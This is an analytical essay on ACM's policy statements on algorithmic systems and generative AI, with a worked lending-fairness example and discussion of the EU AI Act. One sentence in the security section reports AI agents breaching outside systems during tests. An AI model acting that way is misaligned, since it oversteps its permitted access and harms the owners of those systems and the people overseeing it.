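# ACM's policy statements on algorithmic systems and generative AI

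## ACM and how it describes its policy work

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international scientific and educational society, is the world's largest society of computing professionals. It has about 100,000 members, roughly half of them in the United States. Its committees that advise governments on technology have issued three sets of principles on automated decisions and artificial intelligence (AI). The first two, from 2017 and 2022, cover algorithmic systems, meaning software that makes or recommends decisions. The third, from 2023, covers generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound, video or code. None has legal force, so their effect depends on whether legislators, regulators and developers choose to act on them, which in turn depends largely on ACM's standing.

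ACM's claim to that standing rests mainly on expertise. Its members design, build and study the systems that governments want to regulate. Their work covers so much of the field that ACM's chief executive, Vicki Hanson, called the society "a single source of information on a wide range of topics" in ACM's *Premiere Computing Society Names Seasoned Technology Policy Strategist as Policy Director* (2025). Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, dates the US committee to the early 1990s. The committee first became prominent in disputes over key escrow, a scheme under which a third party would hold copies of encryption keys so that the authorities could read protected messages. Government bodies have sometimes recruited ACM's experts directly. ACM reported on the US committee's page that the US Election Assistance Commission appointed Barbara Simons, a former ACM president and a founder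 of the US committee, to chair a special committee on election security.

### The committees and their names

The committees changed their names between the first statement and the second, which makes the documents easy to misattribute. When the first statement appeared in January 2017, the US committee was called the US Public Policy Council (USACM). Its European counterpart, then called EUACM, approved the same text in May 2017. The committees are now the US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) and the Europe Technology Policy Committee (Europe TPC).

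ACM announced a global body, the Technology Policy Council (TPC), on 20 September 2019 and placed its US and European policy committees under it. Clarkson University reprinted the release as *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019). The TPC did not exist in 2017, so "the Council" in a document from that year means the US committee. The division of labour has changed little since the TPC was formed. It oversees policy work worldwide, while the two regional committees deal with policymakers in the United States and Europe.

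### What ACM claims for its advice

On its public policy page, ACM offers policymakers "independent, nonpartisan, and technology-neutral research and resources". It goes a little further on the US committee's page, calling the committee's substantive work "entirely non-partisan and apolitical". ACM makes a narrower promise about TechBriefs, the TPC's short bulletins on single technologies, stating that their "primary goal is to inform rather than advocate for specific policies".

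The promise about TechBriefs does not extend to the statements of principles. ACM lists the two separately among its policy products and describes the statements as "outlining key principles to guide policy on specific technologies", which requires them to recommend something. ACM acknowledged its advocacy more openly on a page from about 2017, headed "Advocating and Educating on Behalf of the Computing Community", though the same page also describes the US committee as a non-partisan "honest broker".

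The committees' record contains a good deal of advocacy. In August 2021 the US committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which was preparing a framework for managing the risks of AI. In its brief letter, *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), the committee urged NIST to consider ACM's code of ethics, commended the 2017 statement and attached a copy, and offered to help "objectively and apolitically". This was mild advocacy, since the committee was recommending ACM's own principles as the foundation for the agency's work.

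A second filing, in March 2022, went into specifics. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked for views on the national plan for AI research, and the committee replied with a letter whose lead author was Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University. Matthews (2022), in *Comments in Response to RFI*, again commended the 2017 statement, but she and her colleagues also asked for several things of their own:

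- a definition of AI broad enough to take in automated decision systems of every kind, simple ones included;
- tiers of systems, ranked by how critical their impact is on individuals and society, with stricter testing, documentation and explanation in the higher tiers;
- the highest standards for systems that affect life and liberty, including independent verification, audit trails (records that let others check later what a system did and why) and analysis of past failures.

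Under such a scheme, a simple scoring formula that helps a judge decide on bail would face heavier demands than a complex neural network that recommends films. Legislators and companies can reasonably disagree about this, since it puts costs on some developers and not others.

In June 2020 ACM's US committee called on governments and private users to suspend facial recognition immediately wherever they knew or could reasonably foresee that its use would be "prejudicial to established human and legal rights" (ACM, 2020). The committee did not ask for a general ban, and its chair, James Hendler, said that the technology had "many benign uses and a bright future". The call would probably not cover a person unlocking a phone with their face, but it would cover police making arrests based on a biased match. The committee's technical grounds were that the systems too often produced results biased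 by race, ethnicity and gender. Someone could accept all of this evidence and still prefer accuracy standards or a warrant requirement to a suspension. The committee chose a suspension on the basis of a judgement about rights. In the same year it joined an open letter asking governors and state election directors not to use internet voting in that year's elections.

ACM's adjectives blur two kinds of neutrality. A body is neutral between parties if it favours no party or candidate and gives the same advice whoever holds office. It is neutral between policies if it sets out the options and their consequences and leaves the choice to others. ACM can fairly claim to be neutral between parties. Its US committee called for the facial recognition suspension in 2020, under a Republican administration, and sent its two letters on AI to agencies under a Democratic one. In the letter of March 2022,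 it supported all eight strategies in a research plan that the previous administration had published. ACM cannot claim to be neutral between policies in its statements, its filings or the call for suspension. Even the TechBriefs sometimes take a position on policy. By ACM's own summary, the first of them, on computing and climate change, found a need for "enforceable governmental policies and law".

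The term "technology-neutral" presents a similar difficulty. In regulation, it usually describes rules that apply to what a system does, regardless of the technique it uses. The 2022 filing fits that description very well because it called for scrutiny based on a system's impact rather than the complexity of its algorithm. The call to suspend facial recognition fits less well because it singles out one technology, although the committee tied the suspension to harmful circumstances of use.

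The article in Communications of the ACM describes the US committee as "free from the influence of product vendors or other vested interests". The first Technology Policy Council had ten members, eight from universities, one from Google and one from Intel. Because some members' employers have a stake in the rules, ACM's independence has to come from its procedures and its volunteers' conduct. The council's membership is not evidence that either company steered it, and a technical body with nobody from industry would know less.

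### Whose position a statement is

ACM's first policy statement on algorithmic systems, from 2017, is the position of its US Public Policy Council and, from May of that year, of its European committee as well, though headlines tend to attribute ACM's policy statements to ACM itself or to "computer scientists". *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), the release that accompanied the statement, ends with a disclaimer that the Council's statements represent its own views and "do not necessarily represent the views of the Association". According to the release, a working group on algorithmic accountability began the effort, and policy statements start in a committee before the full Council approves them.

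Few of ACM's members take part in its policy work. The US committee reports more than 170 members, about one in 600 of ACM's membership. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) lists two lead authors, eight important contributors and fifteen other people who commented or helped. Several names recur across the documents. Matthews sat on the first Technology Policy Council and led the filing of March 2022, and Stuart Shapiro, who chaired the US committee in 2017, contributed to the 2022 text. None of this counts against the principles, since specialists are better placed to write them than programmers at large. But the committees do not claim that the principles represent the views of ACM's 100,000 members.

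The two committees also seem to have become more willing to call for regulation. In their joint article in Communications of the ACM, they left the question open, writing that industry might regulate itself if it could agree on standards, and that policymakers could use the principles if they decided regulation was necessary. By October 2022, Baeza-Yates and Matthews were writing that public policies "are necessary to require, or at least encourage" impact assessments, explanation and auditing, because market forces could not be expected to produce these practices where a company's interests differ from society's.

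### The Code of Ethics

ACM's best-known normative text is the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, which is separate from its statements of principles. ACM adopted a code in 1972, revised it in 1992 and issued the present version in 2018. ACM's *Key Issues and Resources* describes it as the profession's international "gold standard". The Code tells individual professionals how to behave, and ACM expects its members to follow it and accepts complaints against those who may have broken it. The statements of principles have no complaints procedure. They are presented as consistent with the Code, but many of their demands are directed at regulators and at institutions that use algorithms, over which ACM has no authority.

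In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the Code affects decisions. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Every participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. By random assignment, 34 students and 56 professionals learned only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 29 students and 49 professionals learned that the backbone was the ACM Code, saw a short version of it and received a link to the full text. Participants then responded to 11 short scenarios, choosing between two actions or answering that they were unsure. Seven scenarios came from dilemmas that developers had posted on the question-and-answer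 site Stack Exchange, and four came from an earlier study of corporate codes.

The two groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree on any of the 11 scenarios, among students or among professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to behave differently under inspection. In that scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had the Code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not have it. The researchers repeated the analysis after excluding students who had neither opened the full Code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the company's background page, and again found no statistically significant difference.

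The result does not show that the Code has no effect. The comparison group had also heard that the company took ethics seriously, so the experiment measured what the Code adds to a general reminder, which may be less than what it adds when there is no reminder. The sample was also small enough to miss a modest effect. In a scenario about collecting user data, 8 of 29 students given the Code chose the first of the two actions, compared with 15 of 34 without it, and the professionals differed in the same direction (15 of 49 compared with 22 of 56). Those differences may be due to chance, which a larger study could have tested better. Participants also reported only what they would do, without pressure from a deadline or manager. Still, the study does not support ACM's hope that the Code will serve as a basis for ethical decisions. One likely reason, suggested by *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025),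 a later study of software practitioners, is that such codes often lack guidance that developers can act on.

In a more encouraging incidental finding, none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the cheating software. The students were not randomly assigned to know the story, so knowing it may not explain their answers, but McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases could teach developers more than a list of principles does.

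This evidence bears only indirectly on the policy statements, and mainly on the purpose they share with the Code, which is to influence computing professionals. When the 2017 principles appeared, Shapiro said that they would "keep computing professionals on the lookout" for bias, but there is little reason to expect a two-page statement to influence a developer who ignores the Code. The principles can also work through legislation, which the experiment did not test. If a legislature required institutions to record their models, data and decisions, as the principles recommend, a developer would build the log because the law required it, whether or not she had heard of ACM.

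Testing that route would require tracing the principles into reports, standards and laws. ACM's older policy page gives an early example, in which the European Commission's scientific advisers cited the 2017 principles in a report on cybersecurity. The citation shows that the principles reached the advisers, but not that they changed the advisers' recommendations.

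## The 2017 and 2022 statements on algorithmic systems

The principles that the Commission's advisers cited come from USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), a two-page document dated 12 January 2017. The working group behind it was about seven months old, and its co-chair, Matthews, co-wrote the text, according to UnBias' *USACM panel on algorithmic transparency and accountability* (2017). The US and European committees jointly reissued the statement on 25 May. Renee Dopplick, ACM's director of public policy, explained to members that a joint release "strengthens our ability to further expand our policy and media impacts". Her message appears in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), published by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI).

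### The seven principles of 2017

The US committee was concerned about decisions about individuals in areas such as education, credit, healthcare and employment. An algorithm can get these wrong because its data or design is biased, because it contains a bug, or because its designers' assumptions no longer hold. Outsiders, such as a rejected applicant, often cannot tell whether a decision was biased, mistaken or sound. The model may be hard to explain, and its owner may find disclosure too expensive or be unable to release the data without breaching someone's privacy.

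Before listing its principles, USACM said that policymakers should hold institutions that use algorithms to the same standards as institutions where people make the decisions. The principles address several audiences.

| 2017 principle | Whom it addresses | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Owners, designers, builders, users and other stakeholders | Know how bias can enter a system and what harm it can cause |
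| Access and redress | Regulators | Encourage ways for affected people to question decisions and obtain redress |
| Accountability | Institutions using algorithms | Answer for the algorithm's decisions, even if nobody can explain them in detail |
| Explanation | Systems and institutions using algorithms | Explain the procedure and the individual decisions (encouraged only) |
| Data provenance | Builders | Keep a description of how the training data was collected and explore its possible biases |
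| Auditability | Nobody in particular | Record models, algorithms, data and decisions, so that an audit is possible if someone suspects harm |
| Validation and testing | Institutions | Validate models rigorously, document the results and test routinely for discriminatory harm; publish the tests (encouraged only) |

The 2017 principles deliberately leave open what counts as a fair decision. Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, explained that the statement aimed to make human oversight possible and did not set "specific ethics for systems". Once people can inspect a system, they can compare it with their own ethical standards. In a note, she added that societies rank values differently when, for example, an individual's well-being conflicts with that of society as a whole. The modest aim of enabling oversight makes the principles easier to defend, since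 people who disagree about fairness can still agree that a lender should keep records.

The authors also knew they were asking for some things nobody yet knew how to do. In their article in Communications of the ACM, they asked how institutions should log automated decisions, how anyone could explain a large neural network to policymakers, and how such a network could comply with discrimination law when it can infer race or gender from other data. Shapiro conceded in ACM's release that following the principles "cannot guarantee" unbiased algorithms.

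### The nine principles of 2022

The two committees dated the 2022 statement 18 October, and ACM (2022) announced it two weeks later. At six pages, it is three times as long as the 2017 statement. It opens with four recommendations: builders and operators should meet the standards that apply to people making equivalent decisions, developers should assess a system's impact before deploying it, policymakers should mandate audit trails, and operators should be responsible for their decisions whether or not they use an algorithm. The recommendations are followed by nine principles, which ACM reused in its 2023 text on generative AI, and then by a section on governance and trade-offs.

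| 2022 principle | Main demands | Origin in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and competency | Authorisation, expertise in the field of use, a scientific basis, legal and ethical assessment | New |
| Minimizing harm | Awareness of errors and biases, routine impact assessments, mitigation | Awareness; part of validation and testing |
| Security and privacy | Good practice at every stage of the system's life | New |
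| Transparency | Documentation of data, variables and models; third-party testing; independent verification of critical systems | Data provenance; part of validation and testing |
| Interpretability and explainability | Explanations of procedures and of individual decisions | Explanation |
| Maintainability | Continuing evidence of soundness, a log of errors, retraining or replacement | Mostly new; part of validation and testing |
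| Contestability and auditability | Ways to question outcomes and obtain redress; records for audit | Access and redress; auditability |
| Accountability and responsibility | Responsibility for the whole system in its context; a plan for fixing problems | Accountability |
| Limiting environmental impacts | Estimates of emissions, and emissions in proportion to the accuracy needed | New |

The most important addition in the 2022 statement is the principle of legitimacy and competency. It covers whether an institution should use an algorithm at all, whereas the 2017 principles are mostly about how to build and run one. The system needs a scientific basis, and the people it affects need to regard it as legitimate. Baeza-Yates and Matthews give the example of a system that infers personality from photographs of faces. They say it fails this test and nobody should deploy it.

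The other additions are less far-reaching. The 2017 statement treated privacy mainly as a reason for withholding information, whereas the 2022 text also requires developers to protect it. The maintainability principle covers systems that were sound at launch but have since become unreliable, as when an operator uses facial recognition on a wider population than the one in its training data. The environmental principle differs most from the others because carbon emissions affect everyone, not just the person whose application is under review. Under this principle, emissions should be "reasonable", but no figure is given.

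Several of these changes have precedents in Matthews's article, which describes ten harmful practices in deployed systems. One is reusing software for purposes its designers never expected. For example, a system for predicting earthquakes was turned into a tool for predicting crime, even though sending police to a district changes where arrests happen, and an earthquake forecast has no such effect on earthquakes. Another is vendors' resistance to scrutiny. In New York, defence experts went years without access to the source code of a program that matched DNA samples to suspects. When one expert finally reviewed the code, it contained undisclosed methods that discarded data that might have helped the defence.

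The 2017 statement accepted that privacy, trade secrets or the risk of people gaming a system could justify limiting access to qualified people. The 2022 statement keeps that exception but adds that developers may not use such concerns to limit third-party scrutiny or to avoid admitting and repairing errors.

The 2022 statement omits two requests made in 2017. The 2017 statement asked builders how they had collected their training data, while the 2022 statement asks developers how they selected their datasets. A lender that bought its data could explain how it selected the data without knowing how anyone had collected it. The 2017 statement also encouraged publishing the results of discrimination tests, whereas the 2022 statement asks institutions to publish their auditing strategies.

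### How firm the wording is

Both statements usually use the verb "should". The 2017 principles use the weaker "encourage" for redress, explanation and the publication of test results, arguably the points where institutions would be least comfortable with a firm duty. The words "must", "require" and "mandate" do not appear.

The 2022 statement is firmer than the 2017 one in several places. Besides calling for mandatory audit trails, Baeza-Yates and Matthews adopt two requests from the US committee's March 2022 filing. The first is compulsory independent verification, which they request for systems with a "critical impact on life and well-being". The second is tiers of impact, which they apply mainly to transparency. They also say that an organisation that detects a problem should document how it will fix it and when it would suspend or terminate the system.

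But the 2022 statement is weaker on data documentation. It says developers "are encouraged" to document their data, whereas the 2017 statement says builders "should" keep a description of theirs. Its provisions on explanation and redress are no firmer than before. It demands audit trails, but its closing section also accepts public policies that merely encourage auditability, so a legislator who wanted to weaken a proposed mandate could quote it. The statement also describes its nine principles as "inspirational" and says that law and public policy must determine liability.

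### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows the practical effect of these differences. A lender's model gives each of 10,000 applicants from two groups either a 90% or a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender approves everyone with a 90% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Approved (score of 90%) | 4,500, or 75% | 2,000, or 50% |
| Refused (score of 50%) | 1,500 | 2,000 |
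| Would repay a loan | 4,800, or 80% | 2,800, or 70% |
| Would repay, but refused | 750, or 16% of those who would repay | 1,000, or 36% |
| Would default, but approved | 450, or 38% of those who would default | 200, or 17% |

Under the 2017 statement, the lender would describe how it collected its data, validate the model and test it for discriminatory harm before launch. The test would reveal the gap between 75% and 50%. The lender could still launch the model, because none of the principles makes the launch depend on the test result.

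Under the 2022 statement, the lender would first have to show that it had the authority and expertise to build the system. It would then assess the likely impact and, having found the gap, apply "appropriate mitigations". Since the committees name credit as a high-impact area, the stricter transparency requirements would apply. It is debatable whether a loan is critical enough to a person's well-being to call for independent verification. Under the statement, people should also intervene when the system's confidence is low. A score of 50% is as uncertain as a yes-or-no prediction can be, so on one reading the lender's staff would have to review all 3,500 refusals. That would be expensive, and the committees give no threshold for when it is necessary.

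Suppose a refused applicant in group B complains. Both statements make the lender responsible for the decision, encourage it to explain the decision and call for records that an auditor could examine. The 2022 statement adds that the records should allow someone to replicate the result, and it warns against explanations made up afterwards that do not reflect how the system reached its decision. Neither statement gives the applicant a right to a new decision, sets a deadline for the lender's reply or includes a rule on compensation. Her ability to challenge the refusal depends largely on whether regulators have encouraged lenders to provide a way to do so.

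An audit now finds that an import error halved the recorded income of 400 refused applicants, 300 of them in group B, and that the model would have approved them all with the correct figures. The 2017 principles make the lender responsible but prescribe no repair. Under the 2022 principles, the lender should log the error, correct the system and write down the conditions under which it would stop using the system. The lender chooses those conditions, and has to write them down only once someone has detected a problem. No principle explicitly requires it to contact the 400 people. Correcting the error would raise the approval rates to 77% and 58%, which would still leave a gap of 19 percentage points.

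Whether that remaining gap is unfair depends on the measure of fairness, and neither statement chooses one. The original model met one common standard, calibration, because a given score meant the same chance of repayment in both groups. If the lender wanted equal approval rates, it could make 1,000 more loans to low-scoring applicants in group B, of which about 500 would default. If it wanted creditworthy people in both groups to face the same risk of refusal, it would have to make about 1,125 more loans, and group B's approval rate would rise to 78%, above group A's. Both remedies treat people with identical scores differently because of their group, which may be unlawful.

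Better engineering would not remove this conflict, because it is mathematical. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for people who have the predicted property, and equal average scores for those who lack it. It proves that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the property is equally common in both groups. The lender cannot satisfy all three, because its groups repay at 80% and 70%. Among people who would repay, the average score is 84% in group A and 76% in group B. The theorem, which was available four months before the first statement, also applies to human judgement, so the committees' rule that algorithms should meet human standards does not resolve the conflict.

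*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution. It separates the score from the decision based on it and shows that in many settings the scores can be calibrated while the decisions have equal error rates. The lender could use this method, but it would still have to decide whether equal error rates were worth the drawbacks. A real lender would also lack some of the data in the table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and neither statement's record-keeping would supply that information.

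Since the 2022 statement leaves liability to law, the lender's liability depends on where and when it operates. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) summarises the "effects test" that US credit rules long included. Under that test, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group was unlawful, even without intent, unless it served a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory alternative could not reasonably meet. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, abolished the test in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), reasoning that the credit statute does not authorise it. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

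If group B is a protected group, the gap in approval rates could have exposed the lender to liability under the old rule, but the gap alone does not under the new one. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, including through proxies, and the Supreme Court has recognised claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act, which may matter for mortgages. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, that two organisations represented by the Center sued over the change on 29 October. For now, a lender could follow ACM's principles, discover a large disparity and have no duty under the federal credit rule to reduce it.

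### Enforcement and trade-offs

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019), the best-known criticism of such principles, predates the 2022 statement. Mittelstadt counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles or values for AI and compared their approach with medical ethics. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing boards that can punish them. AI developers have little of this. ACM can expel a member, but programmers generally need no licence, so an expelled member can go on working. Mittelstadt also argued that words such as "fair" hide political disagreements that surface only when someone has to build a system.

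The lending example supports him on fairness. The evidence on practical effect is weaker than it appears. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) repeats the claim that there is little evidence ethics frameworks have changed how people design AI, but it cites Mittelstadt for this and so adds no independent support. It also cites surveys in which developers report pressure to put performance and innovation ahead of ethics, which would help explain a weak effect.

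Mittelstadt's criticism is weaker against ACM's demands for records and audits. An instruction to log data and decisions is concrete, and people with opposing views of fairness can follow it. He himself recommends documentation of models and datasets, independent auditing and binding accountability structures.

The 2022 statement leaves enforcement to lawmakers. This is sensible for a body with no power over companies, and European law shows that it can work in principle. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that the category includes most systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness. The requirement is not proof of ACM's influence, and it does not yet apply to lenders. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that legislators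 postponed the obligations for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

The answer on trade-offs is weaker. Baeza-Yates and Matthews leave them to the professionals who apply the principles, expecting them to use their knowledge of the field and consult stakeholders. The section does give some usable guidance. Secrecy can limit who examines a system but cannot prevent outside examination, and a high-impact system may need to be more explainable. They also advise weighing errors by their consequences: a missed diagnosis can be much worse than a false alarm, while in criminal justice a false positive can imprison an innocent person. That advice would help the lender compare a bad loan with a wrongful refusal, but not decide how to distribute wrongful refusals between the two groups.

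Leaving that choice to professional judgement is likely to produce inconsistent results. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) describes two development teams facing the same conflict, where one seeks the best overall consequences and the other protects whoever is worst off. At the invented lender, the first team might keep the model as it is, and the second might approve more applicants from group B. Both could say they had followed the 2022 statement. An interview study, *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), concluded that such decisions should not fall to designers and developers alone.

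The committees ask for consultation, which should help but may not be enough. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. The interviewees often had genuine ethical commitments, but their professions and institutions shaped which concerns they noticed and acted on. Some concerns were narrowed or deferred before they could affect a design. The study is small and its field is unusual, but it gives a reason to doubt that consulting applicants would be enough to make a lender act on what they said.

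ACM's committees had good reason not to pick one measure of fairness for everyone, since that is a political choice that computing expertise can't settle. But they could have asked each institution to name the measure it uses, report how its system performs on the main alternatives, and explain its choice. The closest they come is a clause in the first principle that all relevant stakeholders should understand a system's trade-offs between benefit and harm. A firmer clause would have suited the aim Matthews described, because it would let outsiders judge the lender's choice without requiring ACM to make it.

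## The 2023 principles for generative AI

ACM's committees wrote the 2022 statement mainly for systems that make decisions about people, such as the lender's model. The following month OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on almost any subject, and systems could now harm people through what they wrote as well as what they decided. Ravi Jain, who chaired the TPC's working group on generative AI, said that the technology had been "in the works for years" but that ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney had made its dangers and opportunities visible. BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023) reports his remarks and credits ACM's response to Jain, Matthews and Alejandro Saucedo.

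That response was the *Principles for the Development, Deployment, and Use of Generative AI Technologies*, which ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* dates to 27 June 2023. The TPC and its US and European committees issued it jointly, eight months after the 2022 statement. It drew on a January 2023 TechBrief. The brief's lead author, Ben Shneiderman, wanted organisations to develop cultures of safety, as Medsker (2023) reported in *AI Policy Matters*. The three groups that issued the principles expected existing ways of avoiding harm to be inadequate, but they did not join the campaign, begun that spring, for a six-month pause in developing the largest models.

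The text has eight principles, of which four are new and four adapt principles from 2022. The committees also reaffirmed the other five 2022 principles without change: legitimacy and competency, minimizing harm, interpretability and explainability, maintainability, and accountability and responsibility. The table closely follows the wording of the law firm Baker Botts's abridgment of the eight in *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*.

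| 2023 principle | Origin | Who would have to act | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on deployment and use | New | Lawmakers and providers | Assess risks and consider ranking them, from unacceptable to minimal |
| Ownership | New | Lawmakers | Update intellectual property law to protect human creation without restricting access to permissible data too much |
| Personal data control | New | Providers | Let people opt out of having their data used for training |
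| Correctability | New | Providers | Track and correct errors |
| Transparency | Adapted | Anyone offering a generative AI product | Disclose the use of AI, particularly where it simulates a human |
| Auditability and contestability | Adapted | Providers | Record models, algorithms, data and outputs |
| Environmental impact | Adapted | Developers and operators | Reduce the impact where possible |
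| Security and privacy | Adapted | Developers and users of generated code | Reduce risks such as malware in generated code and "poisoned" training data |

Some of the five reaffirmed principles fit generative AI awkwardly. The legitimacy principle calls for an institution to have expertise in the field where it uses a system. A lender can show that it understands credit, but the provider of a general-purpose chatbot cannot be an expert in every field where its customers might use it, so the duty would have to fall on each customer.

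### Ownership and the adapted principles

In the ownership principle, ACM asks lawmakers to solve a problem. Jain asked who owns something that AI generates and who is liable for it. Suppose a designer uses one company's app, built on another company's model, to make a logo that closely resembles an illustrator's work. The illustrator might have a complaint against the designer or either company, and the principle does not specify which.

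In ACM's *Response to US Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* (2023), the US committee warned that requiring permission for every copyrighted work used in training might only inconvenience a chatbot company but be prohibitive for a university. It also quoted a member, Lee Hollaar, who said that special requirements for AI make little sense without a precise definition of it. Twenty months earlier, the same committee had asked the White House for a very broad definition. The two positions are compatible, since a broad definition suits rules on decisions about people and a narrow one suits copyright rules that could burden research. The dispute over copyright was still unresolved in September 2026, when the US Justice Department backed OpenAI against The New York Times, as Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

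Transparency is the easiest of the adapted principles to put into practice, and part of it is now law in Europe. From 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act requires systems that interact with people to disclose that they are AI, according to Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance*. ACM has meanwhile relaxed a similar rule for its own authors. RESPECT's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, a conference page, quotes an ACM authorship policy under which any use of generative AI to create content "must be fully disclosed". An updated version, quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, drops the expectation that authors disclose every use and instead sets out what responsible use involves. The authorship policy covers research papers and does not come from the policy committees. Still, the change suggests a limit to the transparency principle, because disclosing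 the use of a tool tells readers little once nearly everyone uses it.

Auditing a generative system requires more records than auditing the lender's model, which gives the same score each time it receives the same application. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time because it usually chooses its words partly at random. To reproduce an answer, an auditor would need the exact version of the model, its settings, any hidden instructions and whatever documents it consulted. A provider that kept all this for every conversation would hold a large store of private information, so auditability conflicts with the privacy principle unless the provider limits what it keeps and who can see it.

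The environmental principle is based on the expectation that generative models will emit more carbon than earlier models. To apply it, a company would need a way to divide training emissions among the many customers who later use the model. The security principle covers threats to a model and flaws in what it produces. A programmer who follows it would check generated code before running it. But Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 AI companies disclosed new cases of AI agents breaching outside systems during tests. The agents themselves carried out those breaches, which is a different problem from malware in code that a person can inspect first.

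### The high-risk clause

The principle on limits contains the strongest demand in any of the three statements. The clause, which BigDATAwire quotes, would forbid anyone to run a high-risk AI system without adequate safeguards, including a human in the loop (a person who must review or approve the system's actions before they take effect) and a clear consensus among relevant stakeholders that the benefits will substantially outweigh the potential harms. The 2022 statement would let the lender launch its model after assessing the impact and applying mitigations, but this clause would make the lender wait for the stakeholders' agreement.

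Matthews explained the reasoning to BigDATAwire in July 2023. She said that using ChatGPT to write a poem, or to phrase something the user already knows well, is safe enough because the user can catch the mistakes. She called relying on it for information the user cannot check "a completely different thing". On this view, the risk depends on the user and the purpose as well as the model. For example, a pharmacist may spot an error in a chatbot's account of a drug interaction that a patient would miss. Matthews wanted providers to say which uses are safe. She also wanted compulsory risk management for the systems with the most severe and most probable consequences, and argued that this narrow focus would not hinder other innovation.

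Her argument has held up better than some of the advice she based on it. She advised against using these models primarily to find information, because they made things up. Models have since become more accurate, and many now search the web before answering, but they still make mistakes that a non-expert can't see.

Baker Botts summarises the principle on high-risk systems as asking providers to assess the risk, but providers have a commercial reason to choose a low rating. Matthews pointed to the EU AI Act as a parallel. In that act, legislators named the high-risk fields, which Forkast lists as employment, credit assessment, essential services, education and law enforcement. A list of fields is more predictable than self-assessment, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. If a recruiter pastes forty CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five, the chatbot becomes a hiring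 tool, possibly without its provider's knowledge. Any rating would have to apply to that use, and the recruiter would share responsibility for it.

The clause does not define "relevant stakeholder" either. The lender's stakeholders would include its staff, investors, regulators and applicants. The applicants include the 1,750 people whom the original model would refuse although they would have repaid. These people have the most to lose, but the lender cannot consult them because neither the lender nor the applicants know who belongs to this group. Consumer groups could speak for them, but much would then depend on who chose the groups.

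If "consensus" means unanimity, a single rival or determined opponent could keep a useful system out of service. If it means a majority, the 6,000 applicants in group A could outvote the 4,000 in group B on a model that favours group A. Standards bodies generally use an intermediate definition, under which there is consensus when no important interest maintains its opposition. That is probably the most sensible reading, but someone would still have to decide which interests are important. ACM's US committee, for example, seeks consensus positions, according to ACM (2024), but a small executive group and a larger secretariat determine its formal positions.

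Even people acting in good faith may be unable to agree that benefits substantially outweigh harms, because they lack a common way to measure either. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) found no consensus on what counts as an AI system's social impact or how to evaluate it, and no body governing these questions. The paper also maintains that no evaluation can justify an application that violates people's rights. ACM's clause is less protective, since a large benefit to many people could outweigh a serious wrong to a few. A category of unacceptable risk, which the same principle suggests, could exclude systems that violate rights before anyone weighs their benefits and harms.

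A legislature could make the clause workable by letting a regulator classify systems, hold a public consultation and decide whether the objections were serious enough to block a system. This would replace consensus with the regulator's judgement, but it would at least produce decisions. Matthews said in 2023 that ACM was working with Senator Chuck Schumer's office and that federal regulation might be only months away. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and AI executives signed a voluntary accord with the president.

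### Correcting errors and opting out

Under the correctability principle, providers would keep public repositories where people can note a system's errors and, optionally, corrections. For a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, a report can identify a bad answer without showing where in the model the error came from. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and each answer depends on a great many of them. Such reports are better suited to a database, where a clerk can find the field that lists the wrong income for a loan applicant and change it.

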